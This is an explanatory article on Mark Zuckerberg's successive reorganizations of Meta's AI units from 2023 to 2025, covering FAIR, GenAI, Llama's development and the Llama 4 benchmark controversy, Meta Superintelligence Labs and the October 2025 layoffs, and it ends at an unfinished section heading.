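# Mark Zuckerberg's reorganizations of Meta's AI units, 2023 to 2025

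## The 2023 GenAI group and the 2024 transfer of Meta's research lab

Between February 2023 and October 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Meta, repeatedly reorganized the teams that research artificial intelligence, train the company's models and build AI features for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. He gathered teams into a product group for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or video), moved the company's research lab alongside it, and later split the product group in two. In mid-2025 he put all of these units into a new organization, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta announced some of the changes, and reporters learned of others from internal memos. Much of the criticism comes from former employees, some of them anonymous.

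FAIR, the long-term research lab, is the oldest of the units. It opened in December 2013 as Facebook AI Research and is now called Fundamental AI Research. Zuckerberg chose Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University, to run it. LeCun had made his name in the late 1980s with convolutional neural networks, which let computers read handwritten digits and later transformed computer vision. According to a Fortune (2025) profile, he shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) reports that LeCun's first question about the job was whether Facebook would release the lab's work as open source, and that Zuckerberg told him not to worry. LeCun gave up the directorship in 2018 but stayed on as chief AI scientist. Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University, began directing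 the lab in 2023, according to Fortune's (2025) report on her resignation.

Between 2022 and mid-2025, FAIR reported first to Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, and then to Chris Cox, the chief product officer. Bosworth runs Reality Labs, the division for virtual-reality headsets and augmented-reality glasses, and Cox oversaw the apps.

### The breakup of the central AI organization, June 2022

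Until June 2022, FAIR belonged to a central organization, Meta AI, led by vice president Jerome Pesenti. Meta AI also included applied teams working on recommendations, advertising, augmented reality and the responsible use of AI. On June 2, Meta (2022) announced in a post by its chief technology officer that it was breaking up Meta AI. According to the post, Pesenti had concluded that a central unit gave the company leverage in some areas but struggled to get its work as deep into the products as Meta wanted, because "the last mile proves to be too far for downstream teams". The reorganization, which Pesenti had planned, left him no central organization to run, and he left the company that month.

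The people working on recommendations, advertising and user protection joined product engineering, the augmented-reality team joined Reality Labs, and the Responsible AI team joined Social Impact. The product groups now owned their AI systems, on condition that they kept investing in both new and existing techniques. FAIR served no single product, so it had no obvious place among these groups. It joined the research arm of Reality Labs with its mission and charter unchanged, while Pineau took on a cross-company leadership group that would evaluate Meta's progress in AI.

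It is unclear how much this changed for FAIR. *Meta's AI research lab is 'dying a slow death,' some insiders say* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the move prompted many of its researchers to leave. Zuckerberg remembered the move as close to a formality. He told The Verge, in an interview partly published in Heath's *Inside Meta's big AI reorg*, that FAIR had operated pretty independently under Bosworth and that he did not think its leaders even went to Bosworth's staff meetings. Both accounts could be true, since researchers can see a reorganization as a demotion even if it changes little in their daily work.

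The bigger weakness of the 2022 design was its assumption that AI in a product would be a special-purpose system. Kahn (2024) points out in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent* that Meta's product teams had mostly wanted such systems, for example to tag friends in photos or catch fake accounts. It makes sense for each team to own a system like that. But a large language model is very expensive to train, and a single one can serve every app, so dividing AI work among product teams leaves no particular team responsible for building it.

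### The GenAI group, February 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Earlier that month, FAIR had released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific texts. Galactica cited papers that did not exist and wrote about the benefits of eating crushed glass, and Meta's researchers withdrew the demo after three days of criticism. The lab spent the winter on a new family of models, LLaMA (later written Llama), and released it on February 24, 2023. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presented it as a tool for researchers who lacked large amounts of computing infrastructure.

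Three days later, on February 27, Zuckerberg announced on Facebook and Instagram that he was creating "a new top-level product group" for generative AI, known as GenAI. Ahmad Al-Dahle led the group and reported to Cox. He had spent 16 years at Apple before joining Meta in 2020 to work on metaverse products. Barinka (2023), in *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg goes big in the chatbot wars*, reported that the group started with dozens of employees from teams across the company, and saw the reporting line to Cox as a sign that Meta meant to work the technology into its whole range of products.

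Zuckerberg's stated aims were modest and almost entirely about features. The group would first build "creative and expressive tools" and later "AI personas" that could help people. He mentioned chat in WhatsApp and Messenger, image filters and ad formats for Instagram, and experiments with video. Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* reported that longer-term research, including the academic work Meta publishes, would stay outside the group. On this description, FAIR would invent the models and GenAI would turn them into products.

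Al-Dahle described a larger job to Goldman in 2024. He said he had "a big remit" to develop state-of-the-art models and put them into products at record speed. The model development overlapped with what FAIR had just done with Llama, and Zuckerberg had drawn some of the new group's staff from FAIR.

### How Llama left the research lab

The first Llama was a research project in both staffing and purpose. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), a paper with fourteen authors, described models of 7 to 65 billion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training. Meta trained the models only on publicly available data, and the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which is more than ten times larger, on most benchmarks. Meta offered no commercial license and required researchers to apply for access to the weights, the trained parameters that let anyone who holds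 them run and modify the model. The full model still leaked online within weeks.

Demand for the leaked model surprised LeCun and other leaders at Meta, who began holding weekly calls about whether to release the next version openly. Pineau and LeCun argued for an open release. Other executives worried about legal exposure and how Meta would charge for a model it had given away. Zuckerberg decided in favor, and Llama 2 came out on July 18, 2023, free for research and commercial use.

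*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) lists 68 authors under the affiliation "GenAI, Meta", which replaced the "Meta AI" of the first Llama paper. It came out only five months after the group began with dozens of staff. The 68 include six of the fourteen people who wrote the first Llama paper, among them Hugo Touvron, the first author of both, and eight of the nine who wrote the Galactica paper.

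Reporters disagree about who should get credit for Llama 2. Goldman wrote in 2025 that Pineau and FAIR developed the first two versions of Llama, and that a GenAI team under Manohar Paluri, a Meta vice president, then took over. Kahn credits Llama 2 to GenAI. The paper's byline favors Kahn's account, and by July 2023 the model belonged to the product group. But many of the people on the byline who knew how to train these models had come from FAIR, so someone could reasonably remember Llama 2 as the lab's work. No one disputes that GenAI built the later versions.

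The Llama 2 paper helps explain why the work moved. In it, Touvron and colleagues argued that the open models of the day, including the first Llama, could not replace closed "product" models such as ChatGPT, whose makers had given them extensive extra training to match what people want from an assistant. Llama 2-Chat was an attempt to do the same with an open model. The team first trained the model on examples of good answers. People then compared pairs of answers, and the team trained a second model to predict their preferences and used those predictions to adjust the first model over several rounds. The team also added safety training and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output.

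All of this takes annotators, engineers and a great deal of hardware. The largest Llama 2 model took about 1.7 million hours of processor time. The largest model in the first Llama family had taken roughly 1 million, based on the paper's figure of 21 days on 2,048 processors of the same type. That spending is easier to justify for an assistant meant for billions of users than for a research paper, and Al-Dahle was responsible for Meta's assistant.

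The drawback of the handover was that it separated research from model building. In February 2023, the people studying how to train a language model efficiently were also training Meta's. Afterward, an idea from FAIR reached Llama only if GenAI adopted it. Computing power also became a source of tension. Former employees told Goldman that FAIR got less of it than the generative AI teams, which Meta would neither confirm nor deny.

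The first Llama paper had fourteen authors, and more than half of them had left Meta within six months of its publication. Two of them founded the French startup Mistral AI, and another, Armand Joulin, went to Apple. The Information reported in September 2023 that many of them had left over a fight for computing resources with another research team at Meta, which was building a rival model that the company later abandoned. If that is right, the creation of GenAI did not start the dispute that led to their departures.

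GenAI continued to absorb staff. In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team, which it had moved to Social Impact the year before. The team had already lost some members to layoffs earlier in 2023, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*. The Information first reported the breakup, and a spokesperson confirmed it to Reuters (2023). Most of the staff went to generative AI and some to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would keep working on preventing harms from AI, and that it wanted them closer to the development of its core products. It had made roughly the same argument in June 2022, but this time most of the staff went to one product group instead of several.

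### FAIR moves to the product organization, January 2024

On January 18, 2024, Zuckerberg announced in an Instagram video that Meta would try to build general intelligence, meaning a single AI system able to do most of the cognitive work a person can. VentureBeat reported that his caption said he intended to "open source it responsibly". He still justified the goal in terms of products, saying the best assistants would need advances in reasoning, planning, coding and memory all at once. He also said Meta would have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the most sought-after hardware for training models.

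This was a sharp change for Meta, whose former head of AI, Pesenti, had dismissed artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "technobabble". Recruitment was part of the motive. Zuckerberg told The Verge that conveying the new goal was important because many of the best researchers want to work on ambitious problems.

The same week, Zuckerberg moved FAIR from Bosworth's organization to Cox's. Pineau and LeCun now reported to Cox, as Al-Dahle already did. In a note to employees obtained by Heath, Cox wrote that bringing FAIR and GenAI closer would give Meta "a more coherent AI research portfolio and roadmap", with Llama as the main vehicle for progress toward AGI. He also expected a simpler process for getting new research past legal, policy and brand concerns, which is understandable after Galactica. According to Zuckerberg, the three men had been discussing how to align the two groups' research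 plans when Bosworth suggested that Cox take on the coordination, so that disagreements would no longer have to go up through two executives.

Zuckerberg said the two teams would come "closer together", and Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg is the latest billionaire* reported that he planned to expand both. He told Heath that the work would still not all be in one place, but that he was making Meta's two main research labs "adjacent". Kahn, however, wrote that Zuckerberg was merging the two divisions into one group, and compared this with Google's 2023 decision to combine its labs Google Brain and DeepMind. A year later, Goldman also described a consolidation into a single group.

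Later events support his view. Google merged its two labs into one organization with one name, while FAIR and GenAI kept separate heads who each reported to Cox. In April 2025 Pineau still described FAIR as a distinct organization within Meta. A month later, after Llama 4 was poorly received, Cox split GenAI in two, ending its 27 months as a single group, and left FAIR outside the new structure. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) reported the changes from his memo.

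FAIR kept its name, but current and former Meta employees disagreed about what it was for. Pineau said in 2024 that it made a lot of sense to put the lab close to the apps, since its research had often ended up in products within a few months anyway. A former FAIR leader called the change a "blow". Other former employees told Goldman that Meta had steadily given less priority to open-ended research from then on. One who had left in 2021 saw the same thing happening at Google and Microsoft, which suggests that the reporting line was only part of the cause. Erik Meijer, a former Meta engineer whose team the company laid off in 2022, disagreed with the critics. He thought companies should pay universities to do fundamental research, and corporate labs should work closely with product teams.

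The plan itself was also inconsistent. Zuckerberg gave FAIR the task of developing general intelligence, which Meta prefers to call "advanced machine intelligence", but Cox's note made Llama the main route to it, and Llama belonged to GenAI. LeCun, FAIR's founder and the company's most senior scientist, doubted that language models of this kind would ever reach human-level intelligence. The Decoder reports that he later said he had done almost no work on Meta's language models since the first Llama.

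## The May 2025 split and the creation of Meta Superintelligence Labs

GenAI did well in the first year of this arrangement. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who had worked at Meta, wrote in Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025) that Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, was the first open-weight model to compete with GPT-4. Llama 4 came out on April 5, 2025, and was poorly received. Within three months Zuckerberg had put a newcomer in charge of all of Meta's AI units.

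### Llama 4 and its benchmark scores

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) presented three models. All use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each piece of text passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, so the model needs far less computation to run than its full size suggests. Scout has 109 billion parameters and Maverick has 400 billion, but each uses only 17 billion at a time. Anyone could download these two. Meta only previewed Behemoth, which had nearly two trillion parameters and was still in training. The company called it "among the world's smartest LLMs" and had used it as a teacher for Maverick.

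Developers were unimpressed, and VentureBeat collected their complaints. In one user's test, Maverick solved 16% of 225 coding tasks, well below older models of similar size. Another critic doubted Meta's claim that Scout could take in 10 million tokens (word fragments) at once, because Meta had trained it on passages of at most 256,000. Hobbyists and academics objected that the new models, unlike earlier Llamas, did not come in sizes that ran on modest hardware. Meta also had no "reasoning" model, one that works through a problem at length before answering, while OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek all did. Still, Lambert thought the released Maverick was "quite smart", and its scores were respectable for a model without reasoning.

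The most damaging dispute was over Maverick's score on LMArena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time. Meta advertised a score of 1417, which put Maverick second. But the model on LMArena was what Meta's announcement called an "experimental chat version", not the Maverick that people could download. Lambert called the results "fake", although Meta had disclosed the difference to anyone who read closely.

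Tuning a model to please voters is fine in itself, but tuning for one skill can damage another, and Lambert had seen many open models gain on LMArena while getting worse at math or code. A company that submits a chatty version to LMArena and a different version to a coding test can publish a set of scores that no single model could achieve, while developers need to know what the one model they download can do. The chat version of Maverick wrote long, cheerful answers full of emojis, and it fell from second to fifth when LMArena adjusted for length and formatting, according to The Decoder. LMArena's moderators apologized, tightened their rules and scored the public version, which placed below several older models, including GPT-4o.

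Private testing may also have inflated Maverick's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of LMArena's data, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there in March, just before the release. Google, the next most active company, had tested 10. LMArena did not require companies to release the variants they tested. Every rating contains some luck, so picking the best of many inflates the result. If 27 equally good models were rated with ordinary random error, the highest rating would on average be about two standard errors too high. The audit does not show how much of Maverick's score came from such selection.

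A more serious accusation came from an anonymous post on a Chinese-language forum. The poster claimed to work in GenAI and said managers had suggested mixing benchmark questions into the training data, which would inflate the models' scores. Al-Dahle denied it on X, writing that "that's simply not true and we would never do that". He attributed the models' uneven quality to outside services that had not yet set them up properly, since Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready. Nobody verified the post, and VentureBeat found that readers doubted it was authentic.

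LeCun reopened the matter in January 2026, as he was leaving Meta to start his own company. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he told the Financial Times the results "were fudged a little bit", and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This is compatible with Al-Dahle's statement, which denied training on the test questions, not choosing a different variant for each test. There is good evidence that the team chose variants this way, which Meta later admitted, according to Fortune (2026). The evidence that it trained on the test questions is one unverified post. LeCun was a senior colleague but had not worked on Llama 4.

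Meta had used 32,000 processors to train Behemoth, but the Wall Street Journal reported in May that the company was delaying the model because of internal concerns about its performance and direction. The delay was arguably worse news for Meta than the LMArena affair, because Behemoth was supposed to show that the company could still match the best closed models.

Meta was also losing people. On April 1, four days before the Llama 4 release, Pineau announced that she would leave at the end of May, after eight years at the company. She wrote that it was time to "create space for others", and Fortune reported that she did not announce a successor. Lambert thought her exit probably had nothing to do with Llama 4. McKay reported in *Meta Splits AI Division to Speed Up Product Rollouts Amid Talent Exodus* that only three of the first Llama paper's fourteen authors still worked at Meta by late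 May. Five were at Mistral, whose models compete directly with Llama, and others had gone to Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Most of the eleven had left in 2023, too early for Llama 4 to be the cause, but their absence may have contributed to its problems, since they had averaged more than five years at Meta and knew how to train these models.

### Cox divides GenAI, May 27

On May 27, Cox told employees in a memo that GenAI would split into two teams. Connor Hayes would lead AI Products, which received the Meta AI assistant, the AI features in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and AI Studio, a tool for building custom chatbots. Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel would co-lead AGI Foundations, which received the Llama models and the work on reasoning, multimedia and voice. FAIR stayed outside the new structure, except for one multimedia team that moved to AGI Foundations. Axios, which saw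 the memo, reported that Meta was cutting no jobs and losing no executives, and that some leaders had come from other parts of the company.

Cox said the aim was to "give each org more ownership while minimizing (but making explicit) team dependencies". In the old GenAI, the people adding features to the assistant and the people training the next Llama answered to the same leader, who had to trade one job off against the other. Under separate leaders, Hayes could build on the existing Llama while Al-Dahle and Frenkel worked on the next one. AI Products still depended on AGI Foundations because the assistant ran on Llama. Cox acknowledged this by calling for dependencies to be made explicit, which meant the two teams would have to agree on what each would deliver to the other.

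Hayes gained the most from the split. Al-Dahle gave up the assistant and sole control of Llama, but he still co-led work on the model two months after its worst release. This is hard to reconcile with LeCun's account, in which Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined all of GenAI. LeCun may have been describing the whole summer. The May memo on its own looks like an attempt to ship features faster, and it did little to address the model's quality.

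### Zuckerberg's call to Alexandr Wang

Zuckerberg had been looking for outside advice since April. He contacted Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, a company Wang had cofounded that labels data for training AI models. The two described their exchange in October 2026 on *Cheeky Pint*, a podcast hosted by John Collison, cofounder of the payments company Stripe. As Witman (2026) retells it in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, Wang was in a staff meeting shortly after the Llama 4 release when Zuckerberg messaged him on WhatsApp to ask whether he had time for a call. Zuckerberg remembered the call lasting about 44 minutes. Two days later, Wang sent him a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position.

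Wang's first principle, as Zuckerberg summarized it, was that a lab doesn't need a large staff because "talent density is the thing that matters". The second was a willingness to start from scratch. Zuckerberg said that Meta was unhappy with Llama 4's direction and that he was prepared to rebuild the team. To do that, he needed someone who could persuade the best researchers to leave other labs.

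In a September 2026 interview, which 龙 published in Chinese in *扎克伯格谈Muse*, Zuckerberg explained why Wang's advice appealed to him. He called the aftermath of Llama 4 the most frightening moment, because he had believed Meta was on track. He blamed his decision to organize the team like the groups behind Instagram's recommendations or Meta's advertising, with hundreds or even a thousand people working in parallel. He had come to think that training a language model takes a small group working closely together, as on a shared science project.

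A plausible explanation is that work on a large language model is harder to divide among teams than work on advertising or recommendations. In those areas, many teams can each test small changes on live users and keep the ones that work, and the gains add up. A large language model comes out of a few enormous training runs. The choice of data affects the best choice of architecture, and both affect later training, so someone has to understand the whole process. Adding people requires more coordination, and a bad decision can waste months of computing.

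Meta's history gives the idea some support, since the first Llama came from a far smaller team than the second. But the successful Llama 3.1 also came from the big GenAI organization, so size alone cannot explain what went wrong with Llama 4. Meta had changed several other things at the same time, including the basic architecture. Zuckerberg and Wang also gave this explanation in autumn 2026, while promoting a new product from the organization they had built on the theory.

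### The Scale AI deal

In June, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, and Wang left to join Meta as its first chief AI officer. Wang described the negotiations in an interview with the podcaster David Senra, which 龙 reported in Chinese in *Alexandr Wang谈打造Muse*. He and Zuckerberg had previously spoken about once every six months. On the first few calls, Zuckerberg asked him what Meta should do, and Wang did not know where the conversations were leading until they turned to deal terms. They completed the deal in about five or six weeks. Meta took 49% of Scale, which remained an independent company, and a few of Wang's core colleagues joined him at Meta.

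Meta's $14.3 billion investment valued Scale at about $29 billion. Because Meta received almost half of the company, the common description of the $14.3 billion as the cost of hiring Wang is an overstatement. Still, Zuckerberg could have bought labeled data from Scale under an ordinary contract, whereas he needed the deal to get Wang and the few people he brought with him.

Wang was an unusual choice. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org*, pointed out that he was not a computer scientist and that Meta's many researchers with doctorates might object to this. Zuckerberg justified the choice by calling Wang "the most impressive founder of his generation" and saying that Scale had worked on almost all of the industry's leading models. If the main task was recruiting, that experience could matter more than a research record, because Scale's customers were the labs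 Meta wanted to hire from.

### The June 30 memo

Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) to staff on June 30, in a memo that Fortune obtained and printed in full. He wrote that the new organization included "all of our foundations, product, and FAIR teams" and a new lab for the next generation of models. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Zuckerberg's stated goal was "personal superintelligence for everyone".

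Wang would lead MSL. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software-hosting site GitHub, would "partner with" him and run AI products and applied research. Friedman had been on a Meta advisory group for the previous year, and Goldman reported that he was a longtime investor in Scale. Friedman's job overlapped with the one Cox had given Hayes five weeks earlier, and Zuckerberg wrote only that Friedman would work with Hayes to define his role. Zuckerberg did not mention Cox, Al-Dahle, Frenkel or LeCun. FAIR, which Cox had left outside the May structure, was now in the same organization as the product teams, and LeCun came under Wang.

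The memo also named eleven recruits. Their previous employers and main credits, as Zuckerberg gave them, were:

| Recruit | Came from | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Trapit Bansal | OpenAI | o-series reasoning models |
| Shuchao Bi | OpenAI | GPT-4o voice mode, o4-mini |
| Huiwen Chang | OpenAI | GPT-4o image generation |
| Ji Lin | OpenAI | o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 |
| Hongyu Ren | OpenAI | o1-mini, o3, o4-mini |
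| Jiahui Yu | OpenAI | o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o |
| Shengjia Zhao | OpenAI | ChatGPT, GPT-4, o3 |
| Jack Rae | Google DeepMind | Initial training of Gemini, reasoning in Gemini 2.5 |
| Pei Sun | Google DeepMind | Later training, coding and reasoning for Gemini |
| Joel Pobar | Anthropic | Running trained models efficiently |
| Johan Schalkwyk | Sesame, earlier Google | Maya, a voice assistant |

Eight of the eleven had worked on reasoning models, which Meta most obviously lacked. In practice, talent density meant hiring people who had already built the systems that beat Llama, and Zuckerberg was willing to pay heavily for them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Goldman described offers on that scale as rumored. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said it felt as if someone were "breaking into our home". Zuckerberg had also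 tried to buy whole companies, including Safe Superintelligence, the startup of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and had been turned down.

In the memo, Zuckerberg proposed less drastic changes to Llama than Wang had advised. He wrote that he was excited about the plans for Llama 4.1 and 4.2 and that Meta was "committed to continuing to build out these models", which powered an assistant with more than a billion monthly users. In parallel, a "small talent-dense effort" would begin research on the next generation and try to reach the frontier "in the next year or so". This was a sensible hedge, because a new lab would need many months to produce a model and the assistant needed updates in the meantime. It also left the existing Llama staff maintaining the old models while newcomers started on the new ones, although Zuckerberg said he would ask several people from across the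 AI organization to join the new lab.

Meta appears never to have released either version. In August 2026 its *Llama 4* page still offered only Scout and Maverick, not Behemoth, and the newer models on its developer site all belonged to a different family, Muse. When the first Muse model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, Fortune described Llama 4 as the company's last model before it. So only one of the plan's two parallel tracks produced a model. The podcast's own summary in *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) describes the decision behind MSL as a "complete talent reboot", which fits the outcome better than it fits the memo.

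### Was the May split meant to last?

Cox's structure was in place for 34 days before Zuckerberg put it inside MSL. The dates suggest that Zuckerberg was already planning something larger when Cox announced it. Even if his call with Wang took place as late as April 30, it came almost four weeks before the split. According to 虎嗅网's *Alexandr Wang揭秘Muse诞生内幕* (2026), a longer Chinese version of the Senra interview, the talks moved quickly after the first call and the deal took five or six weeks. On that timetable, Zuckerberg and Wang were well into their negotiations by May 27.

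These are recollections from more than a year later, but Zuckerberg's June memo supports them. He wrote that he had spent "the past few months" meeting people at Meta, other labs and startups to assemble the new group. Some of those meetings must have happened before the split or around the same time. Axios also reported that Meta wanted the smaller teams partly for flexibility as it added technical leaders, though any company might give that reason for a reorganization.

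The split may still have been made in good faith. When Zuckerberg created MSL, he kept both halves of GenAI, left Hayes in place, and promised more Llama releases. He may have wanted Cox to improve the existing teams while he recruited a separate group, without yet knowing whether Wang would come. There is no evidence of how much Cox knew about the talks. The most likely explanation, though an inference, is that Zuckerberg expected the two teams to keep the assistant and Llama going for a while but had stopped counting on them for Meta's next major model. AGI Foundations lasted until August, less than three months after Cox created it.

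## The four-team structure of August 2025 and the October layoffs

On August 19, 2025, seven weeks after Zuckerberg created MSL, Alexandr Wang told its staff in a memo that he was dividing the organization into four teams. "Superintelligence is coming," he wrote, and to reach it Meta would have to organize around research, product and infrastructure. Bloomberg's *Meta Restructures AI Group Again in Pursuit of Superintelligence* (2025) described the change as an attempt to make better use of the expensive talent Meta had just acquired.

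Business Insider published the memo. *Meta wants to speed its race to 'superintelligence'* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Meta did not respond when Fortune asked it to confirm the contents. But Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, confirmed the reorganization itself, writing on X that the company was setting up "a structure for our new superintelligence efforts".

### Wang's four teams

| Team | Led by | Job |
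|---|---|---|
| TBD Lab | Alexandr Wang | Train Meta's largest models |
| FAIR | Rob Fergus, with Yann LeCun heading long-term research | Do long-term research and supply ideas to TBD Lab |
| Products and Applied Research | Nat Friedman | Build the assistant and other AI features |
| MSL Infra | Aparna Ramani | Build computing clusters, data systems and developer tools |

The "TBD" in TBD Lab stands for "to be determined". Field (2025), in *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*, quoted Wang's description of the lab as "a small team focused on training and scaling large models". The lab would work on every stage of training, including reasoning, and Wang also wanted it to explore an "omni model". Glover (2025), in *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?*, noted that Wang did not explain the term and guessed that he meant a model that handles text,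 images and sound together.

TBD Lab also took over Llama, which no longer had a team of its own. This ended the two-track plan in Zuckerberg's June memo, seven weeks after he promised to keep building Llama models. Capital Brief's *Meta splits AI division into four new groups in latest restructuring* cites a New York Times report that Meta would abandon Behemoth, the giant Llama 4 model, after disappointing tests.

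Wang dissolved AGI Foundations, the half of GenAI that had been responsible for Llama since May, after twelve weeks. Glover reported that its members would move to the product, infrastructure and FAIR teams, and noted that Wang had not listed TBD Lab as a destination. The Information reported that five outside hires were expected to lead work at TBD Lab: Jack Rae, Jiahui Yu, Hongyu Ren, Pei Sun and Ruoming Pang, who had come from Apple. Zuckerberg had named the first four among his eleven recruits in June.

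Neither head of AGI Foundations, Ahmad Al-Dahle or Amir Frenkel, was given sole charge of one of the four teams. According to Capital Brief's summary of Bloomberg's account of the memo, both would work on "strategic MSL initiatives" and report to Wang. Glover listed Frenkel as a leader of MSL Infra alongside Ramani, who had been the vice president in charge of AI, data and developer infrastructure. Both accounts could be right if infrastructure was Frenkel's initiative. Al-Dahle, who had once run all of GenAI, now had a vague assignment and no named team. Connor Hayes, who had received the other half of GenAI in May, had already left to run Threads, Meta's rival to X.

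In June, Zuckerberg had said Friedman would "partner with" Wang, but in August Friedman began reporting to Wang. Friedman's team took in the groups working on the assistant, voice, media and developer tools, among others. The New York Times reported that he would run it with Daniel Gross, the former head of Safe Superintelligence, one of the companies Zuckerberg had tried and failed to buy.

Chris Cox, the chief product officer, was the clearest loser outside MSL, because Al-Dahle and LeCun, who had both reported to him, now reported to Wang. SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s exit highlights tensions in Meta’s shifting AI strategy* (2025) noted LeCun's change.

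### FAIR's new duty and a second chief scientist

Wang wrote that FAIR would become "an innovation engine for MSL" and that he aimed to build many of its ideas into TBD Lab's larger training runs. Cox had wanted something similar when he took over FAIR in 2024, but Wang went further by naming a specific team that would use FAIR's research. Glover called this a major shift for a group that had always worked more like an independent academic lab.

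The memo did not set out how ideas would get from one lab to the other. Researchers in the field usually try an idea on small models first, because a full-size training run costs too much to use as an experiment. Many ideas that help a small model do little for a large one, so they retest the promising ones at increasing sizes before using them in the main run. FAIR could do the early tests itself, but TBD Lab would control the late ones and decide what went into the model.

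That arrangement could help with the problem Meta had created in 2023 by separating research from model building. It also gave FAIR a reason to favor work that TBD Lab could use soon. A researcher improving the efficiency of language models would fit in more easily than LeCun, who had doubts about such models. ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups* reported that he and Fergus would run FAIR jointly, with Fergus handling operations and LeCun heading the long-term research. This kept a place for work that did not serve TBD Lab, although Wang now had authority over both men.

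Shengjia Zhao, one of the June recruits from OpenAI, was the chief scientist of MSL. LeCun was still Meta's chief AI scientist, a nearly identical title, and Zhao's responsibilities covered all of MSL, including LeCun's lab. Reports differ on what Zhao ran. Goldman described him as the leader of the research team and one of four group heads under Wang. Bloomberg listed other people as the heads of all four teams, and according to Glover, Zhao was the only senior figure whom the memo did not describe as reporting to Wang. Zhao most likely guided the science across MSL without managing one of its four teams, a role Wang needed someone to fill because he was not a researcher.

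### Counting the overhauls

The Information's *Meta Plans Fourth Restructuring of AI Efforts in Six Months* (2025) had reported the plan four days before the memo, citing three people familiar with it. Many later articles repeated the headline's count of restructurings.

Three of the four reorganizations are easy to identify: Cox's split of GenAI on May 27, Zuckerberg's creation of MSL on June 30, and Wang's four-team structure in August. They match ETCentric's count of a third restructuring in three months. The other one would have to fall between mid-February and mid-August, which rules out the moves of 2023 and 2024. Candidates include the change of leadership at FAIR after Pineau resigned and the appointments that followed the creation of MSL, such as Zhao's appointment or Hayes' move to Threads. Each of these changed who was in charge, but none redrew the units the way the other three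 did, so "three in three months" is the safer figure.

The New York Times' sources thought this reorganization was "likely to be the final one for some time", according to an extract on OODA Loop. They also said Meta was considering shrinking the AI division because it had grown to thousands of people, but had not yet decided. Bloomberg reported that the August changes included no layoffs.

### The hiring pause

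Around the same time, Meta stopped most hiring in MSL. The Wall Street Journal reported the freeze on August 20. Quartz's *Meta said to be pausing its very expensive AI hiring spree*, citing the Journal, said that staff could not transfer between teams and that Wang had to approve any exceptions for outside hires. By then Meta's recruiting drive had brought in over 50 researchers and engineers. OpenAI had lost more than 20 people to Meta and Google at least 13, while Apple, xAI and Anthropic had each lost fewer.

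A memo that Field saw described a temporary pause, with exceptions for "business critical roles", while Meta planned its 2026 budget. Wang's staff would meet weekly to consider them. Stone called both the freeze and the restructuring "mundane", and Wang wrote on X that Meta was "only investing more and more" in MSL.

The evidence does not really support some commentators' reading of the pause as a retreat. Meta had just hired dozens of people at very high salaries and changed most of the reporting lines, so it had good reason to stop and work out where everyone belonged. In July it had told investors that it might spend up to $72 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centers. It also soon made exceptions to the pause. Andrew Tulloch, a cofounder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab who had turned down a reported $1.5 billion offer from Zuckerberg, had joined Meta by October.

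### The October 22 layoffs

On October 22, two months after the four-team memo, Meta cut about 600 jobs from MSL. Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations*, the first report of the layoffs, put MSL's headcount before the cuts at several thousand. Meta confirmed the layoffs the same day, according to AP's *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025). The cuts affected FAIR, the product teams and the infrastructure teams. TBD Lab lost nobody and was still recruiting. It had just hired Ananya Kumar, a research scientist at OpenAI, in addition to Tulloch.

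Wang told American employees that they would learn by 7 a.m. Pacific time whether they still had their jobs. According to Capoot's *Meta cuts 600 jobs from artificial intelligence unit*, a CNBC report, those who had lost their jobs were on a notice period until November 21. Meta ended their internal access and told them not to work during that period, but they could use the time to look for another role at the company. Meta offered severance of 16 weeks of pay plus two weeks for each completed year of service, minus the notice period. R&D World reported that at least 318 of the jobs cut were in Menlo Park, where Meta has its headquarters.

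Capoot reported that MSL had just under 3,000 people after the cuts. Fox Business' *Meta cuts 600 jobs amid AI expansion push* also gave nearly 3,000, but didn't make clear whether that was before or after the cuts. Meta eliminated about a sixth of the organization if the figure is from after the cuts, or about a fifth if it is from before.

The company expected most of these people to find other positions at Meta, though it is not known how many did. Wang encouraged them to apply, writing that "we need their skills in other parts of the company". "Other parts" suggests that he did not expect many of them to return to MSL, where TBD Lab was the only team known to be hiring and sought a very particular kind of researcher.

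### Why these 600 people?

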